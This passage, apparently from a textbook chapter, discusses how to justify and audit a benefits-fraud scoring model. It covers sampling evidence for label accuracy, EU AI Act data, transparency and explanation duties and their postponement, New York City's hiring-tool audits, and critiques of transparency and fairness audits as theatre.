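| Claimants can contest a flag and get it reversed | Partial | An appeal route and staff with the power to reverse a flag |
| All this stays true after release | Partial | Regular checks, and limits at which the office stops using the model |

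The office needs every row of the table, so publishing an unusually clear formula cannot make up for disproportionate investigations. For the top two rows, though, a transparent model is about the best evidence available, because the formula is the calculation. An auditor can confirm that the office uses the published version by recomputing a sample of past scores.

The claim about labels needs evidence from outside the records, because true and false labels can produce the same table and so the same model. A stronger claim needs more evidence. If a share q of the labels is wrong, the chance of finding no error in n random files is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest error rate that is still plausible when a sample contains no errors. After 20 files without an error, the office can say only that fewer than 14 per cent of its labels are wrong. To say that fewer than 1 per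 cent are wrong, it needs about 300 files without an error. To say this of two groups separately, it needs about 300 from each.

The office must also justify its choice of measure for wrong flags. In its original figures, the false discovery rate was the same for both groups, but the false positive rate was not. An assurance case that reported only the false discovery rate would contain no false statement, but it would omit the comparison that matters most to a correctly paid claimant. A reader who knew to ask why the office chose that measure could notice the omission.

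Monitoring is necessary even if nobody changes the formula. Suppose the office simplifies its forms and overpayments in group A fall from 40 to 20 per 100 claimants, while the model keeps the same recall and false positive rate. It now correctly flags 15 people and wrongly flags about 13. The share of group A investigations that involve correctly paid people rises from 25 to 47 per cent, even though the model's curves have not changed.

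### What the AI Act requires of data, and from when

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing people's eligibility for public benefits, so the office's model would probably be covered. *Article 10* (European Commission online edition) requires providers, the organisations that develop such systems, to document where the data came from and how people labelled them, and to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The duty to state assumptions is well suited to catching errors like using health costs to stand for health needs.

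Providers must then examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against the ones they find. The article singles out cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as would happen if the office retrained its model only on claimants the model had flagged. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The Commission's summary of the article, which it says isn't legally binding, omits "to the best extent possible". Article 10 doesn't specify a measure of fairness or a sample size, so two providers could do very different amounts of work and both argue that they had complied.

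These duties were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the regulation postponed the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies would need to demonstrate compliance were late.

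Systems already in use on those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city could therefore launch a benefits model in November 2027, leave it unchanged and have until then to meet Article 10.

Comparing outcomes by ethnic origin requires data on people's ethnic origin. European data protection law generally forbids processing such "special categories" of data, which also include health and religion but not sex or age. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed the data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus also added Article 4a, which extends this exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers, and to providers and deployers of other AI. Article 4a already applies, unlike the duties in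 Article 10, but it only permits the processing, and the text states that the extension creates no obligation to look for bias.

To meet the conditions, the organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Cooley notes that the Commission had proposed a looser test, but legislators restored the requirement of strict necessity. Two further conditions could hinder good audits. Other parties must not receive or access the data, which, if read literally, would prevent an outside auditor from seeing individual records. The auditor would have to write tests for the provider to run, as the journalists did in Amsterdam, and trust the totals. The organisation must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so anyone checking a year later whether the correction lasted may have to collect the data again. Regulators may settle on a more practical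 reading.

*Article 13* requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It does not require a transparent model in the sense of one whose calculation people can read. The provider's instructions must include the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. If the labels behind them are sound, the group figures would support the claim about wrong flags better than any curve. But the instructions go to the deployer, not to claimants. A city that builds its own model is both provider and deployer, so it would be writing the instructions for itself.

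### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

*Article 86* gives claimants a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most kinds of Annex III system and that significantly affect the claimant in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It is debatable whether a flag that only starts an investigation counts as such a decision.

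It is also unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Before the Omnibus, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* listed the right's starting date as 2 August 2026. The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally the right has already taken effect. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules that define a high-risk system, so a deployer could argue that no system meets the definition until December 2027.

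Data protection law already gives people a similar right, and Article 86 applies only where other European law does not provide one. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The court said that telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be a suitable way to do this, but that just handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.

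The ruling means that publishing a readable formula isn't enough to meet the duty, although having one makes the duty easy to meet. Suppose the benefits office flags every claimant who scores above zero. One claimant scores 0.5: a baseline of −1.2, plus 1.0 for four changes of income and 0.7 for a household size recorded as zero. The office can tell her that with a household of three, which adds nothing, she would have scored −0.2 and not been flagged. She has two children, so she can point out the error. An office with an opaque model could give her the same answer by changing the entry and running the model again, so this kind of explanation doesn't require a transparent model.

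Companies often refuse such requests by citing trade secrets. The Court ruled that they must then give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law cannot deny access automatically in every case that involves a trade secret.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the same standard should govern Article 86. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked and to give reasons promptly whenever they refuse. A consumer could then use the explanation to complain to the national authority that enforces the Act. BEUC also hopes that explanations will reveal biased data or poor validation. Article 86 seems not to go that far, since the "main elements" of one decision need not include how the system treats anyone else.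 The claimant with the miscoded household cannot learn from her own score that the same error mostly affects group A.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, requires figures for groups. Since July 2023 the city has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, for each racial or ethnic category and for combinations of them, then divides each rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.5. The law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must reach to pass.

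Equal selection rates can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 40 of each are qualified, and the tool selects 20 of each. The ratio of their selection rates is 1.0. If all 20 selected men are qualified but only 8 of the selected women are, a qualified man had a 50 per cent chance of selection and a qualified woman 20 per cent. To notice this, the auditor would need to know which applicants were qualified, and the law doesn't require anyone to find out. The audit offers part of the evidence for one row of the assurance case.

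Compliance appears to have been poor. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A job applicant therefore cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is exempt or breaking the law.

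The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Enforcement this weak gives dishonest employers little reason to worry about being caught, so the extra work of an audit requirement falls on honest ones.

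### Seeing a system, justifying it and changing it

Even full compliance with these rules might not help a claimant. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), argue that people who call for transparency tend to assume that seeing inside a system gives someone the power to govern it. Of the ten ways they list in which this can fail, the most important here is that disclosure has no effect if the people who receive the information cannot act on it and the people who disclose it have nothing to fear. A household that reads the French benefits formula learns that a low income raises its score, but it cannot use that knowledge to lower the score or stop an inspection.

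Several of their other points apply to readable models too. An organisation can disclose so much that the important facts are hard to find. Systems change, so what someone sees one day may be out of date the next. Transparency can also shift the work of oversight onto individuals who lack the time or training for it. They also object to the idea of looking "inside" a system, because it consists of people and institutions as well as code. A caseworker's habits or a rule about suspending payments can cause harm even when the formula does not. They want critics to look across the whole system.

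Selbst and Barocas make a different objection in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They distinguish two problems that people often confuse: a model is inscrutable if nobody can follow its rules, and nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot see why they should hold. Transparent models solve only inscrutability. Suppose the office's model adds 0.4 to the score of everyone who files a claim after midnight. Anyone can read that rule, but deciding whether it is acceptable requires knowing why late filing is associated with overpayment. Late filing might be associated with confusion about the form, or with shift work and therefore with ethnic origin.

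People tend to fill this gap with intuition, accepting rules that come with a plausible story. Selbst and Barocas think intuition is a poor guide on its own, because it can lead people to reject a surprising relation that is real and accept a familiar prejudice. They want developers to document why they chose the target, the data and the features, so that others can judge the reasons as well as the rule. An assurance case requires similar documentation, and Article 10 partly requires this through its duty to state assumptions.

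Neither paper claims that transparency is dispensable, and their arguments would be much weaker as support for that claim. Someone who wants to contest a decision has to know what to contest. BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who observes that people can't use a right to correct errors without seeing the errors, or a right against discrimination without seeing which factors a decision used. The claimant with the miscoded household could not have complained about an entry she had never seen. Likewise, someone has to see a midnight rule before they can recognize it as objectionable.

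The reply is strongest for errors in a person's own record and for rules that are objectionable as written, but weaker for discrimination through proxies, where a list of factors may look innocent. It also does not refute Ananny and Crawford's main point, since a claimant who has identified the error still needs an official who is obliged to correct it.

### Fairness audits as theatre

Like disclosure, audits may achieve little without power. *Fairness Audits as Theater* (2026), an ICLR blog post, argues that most current fairness audits legitimise harmful systems instead of preventing harm. It identifies three problems. Auditors choose among conflicting measures of fairness, and because the client pays them, they have a reason to choose measures that the system passes. They examine the algorithm apart from the setting where it operates, so they can miss inherited disadvantages and harm to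 small subgroups. Finally, the audit report makes the system look certified and discourages further scrutiny, even though nobody has to act on the findings.

Local Law 144 fits this description well, since employers choose the auditors, the audits use a single family of measures and there is no pass mark. But the post overgeneralizes from a few well-known cases and doesn't count how many audits led to a change. Amsterdam stopped Smart Check after its own tests went badly, and outside research led the developer of the American hospital algorithm to work on reducing its bias. The outcome seems to depend on whether someone has both the results and the authority to stop or change the system.

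The post's proposals are more useful than its verdict. It proposes that the people a system affects should help write the document that describes its purpose, data and known biases. It also proposes using fairness measures to flag possible problems rather than to certify that a system is fair. For example, an organisation would have to justify deployment in writing if one group's false positive rate were more than 20 per cent higher than the others'. Approval would cover only a stated setting and require repeated audits.

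The benefits office would easily set off that alarm, since group A's rate is 2.7 times group B's. But small samples can also set it off by chance. Suppose the true rate is 10 per cent in both groups, and the auditor has 500 correctly paid people from each. In about a third of audits, one group's measured rate will exceed the other's by more than 20 per cent. These false alarms do little harm if they only lead to a written justification, where the small sample can be explained, but they would make this a bad rule for banning systems automatically.

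The post also recommends that auditors check whether people can find out that an algorithm is involved, understand it, challenge the result, obtain a remedy and take part in decisions about its use. Most of these questions belong in the assurance case's row on contesting a flag, and no test of the model can answer them. An auditor could instead file some appeals, or follow real ones, and record how many succeed and how long they take. Participation can also be just for show, as when Amsterdam consulted its welfare recipients and went ahead against their advice. The post calls for affected people to have the power to refuse a system, which goes further than consultation.

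### What auditors need to see, and who pays them

A dishonest provider can supply explanations that misrepresent how its system works, so an auditor cannot base a finding on material the provider has selected. She needs to run the deployed system on records she chooses, and to see the training data and how people produced the labels. To measure outcomes by group, she also needs data on group membership, or a trustworthy third party that holds it. A transparent model shortens this work because she can recompute scores herself, but she still has to verify that the model she is examining is the one that makes the decisions.

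Independence matters as much as access. An auditor whose next contract depends on the client has a reason to be lenient, however much access she has. Payment from a common fund, appointment by a regulator and a right to publish would each reduce that pressure. New York requires independence but lets the employer choose and pay the auditor. The European rules require less independence. Among the uses listed in Annex III, outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems, such as face recognition, so the provider of a benefits model would assess its own compliance.

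The Omnibus does strengthen officials' powers. The European AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, can appoint independent auditors and order companies to keep data, give it access to their systems and explain them. These powers mainly cover AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and systems built on a general-purpose model where the same company or corporate group developed both. A city's additive model for welfare claims falls under national authorities.

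National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain any documentation the Act requires if they need it for their work. They must request it from the authority that enforces the Act, which must get it from the provider or deployer if necessary. The Omnibus preserves any powers these bodies have under other laws to ask a company or city directly. But the documentation records what the provider chose to test. If the provider never rechecked its labels, even the complete file will contain no evidence about their accuracy, and someone will still have to review a few hundred claims to determine what each claimant was owed.
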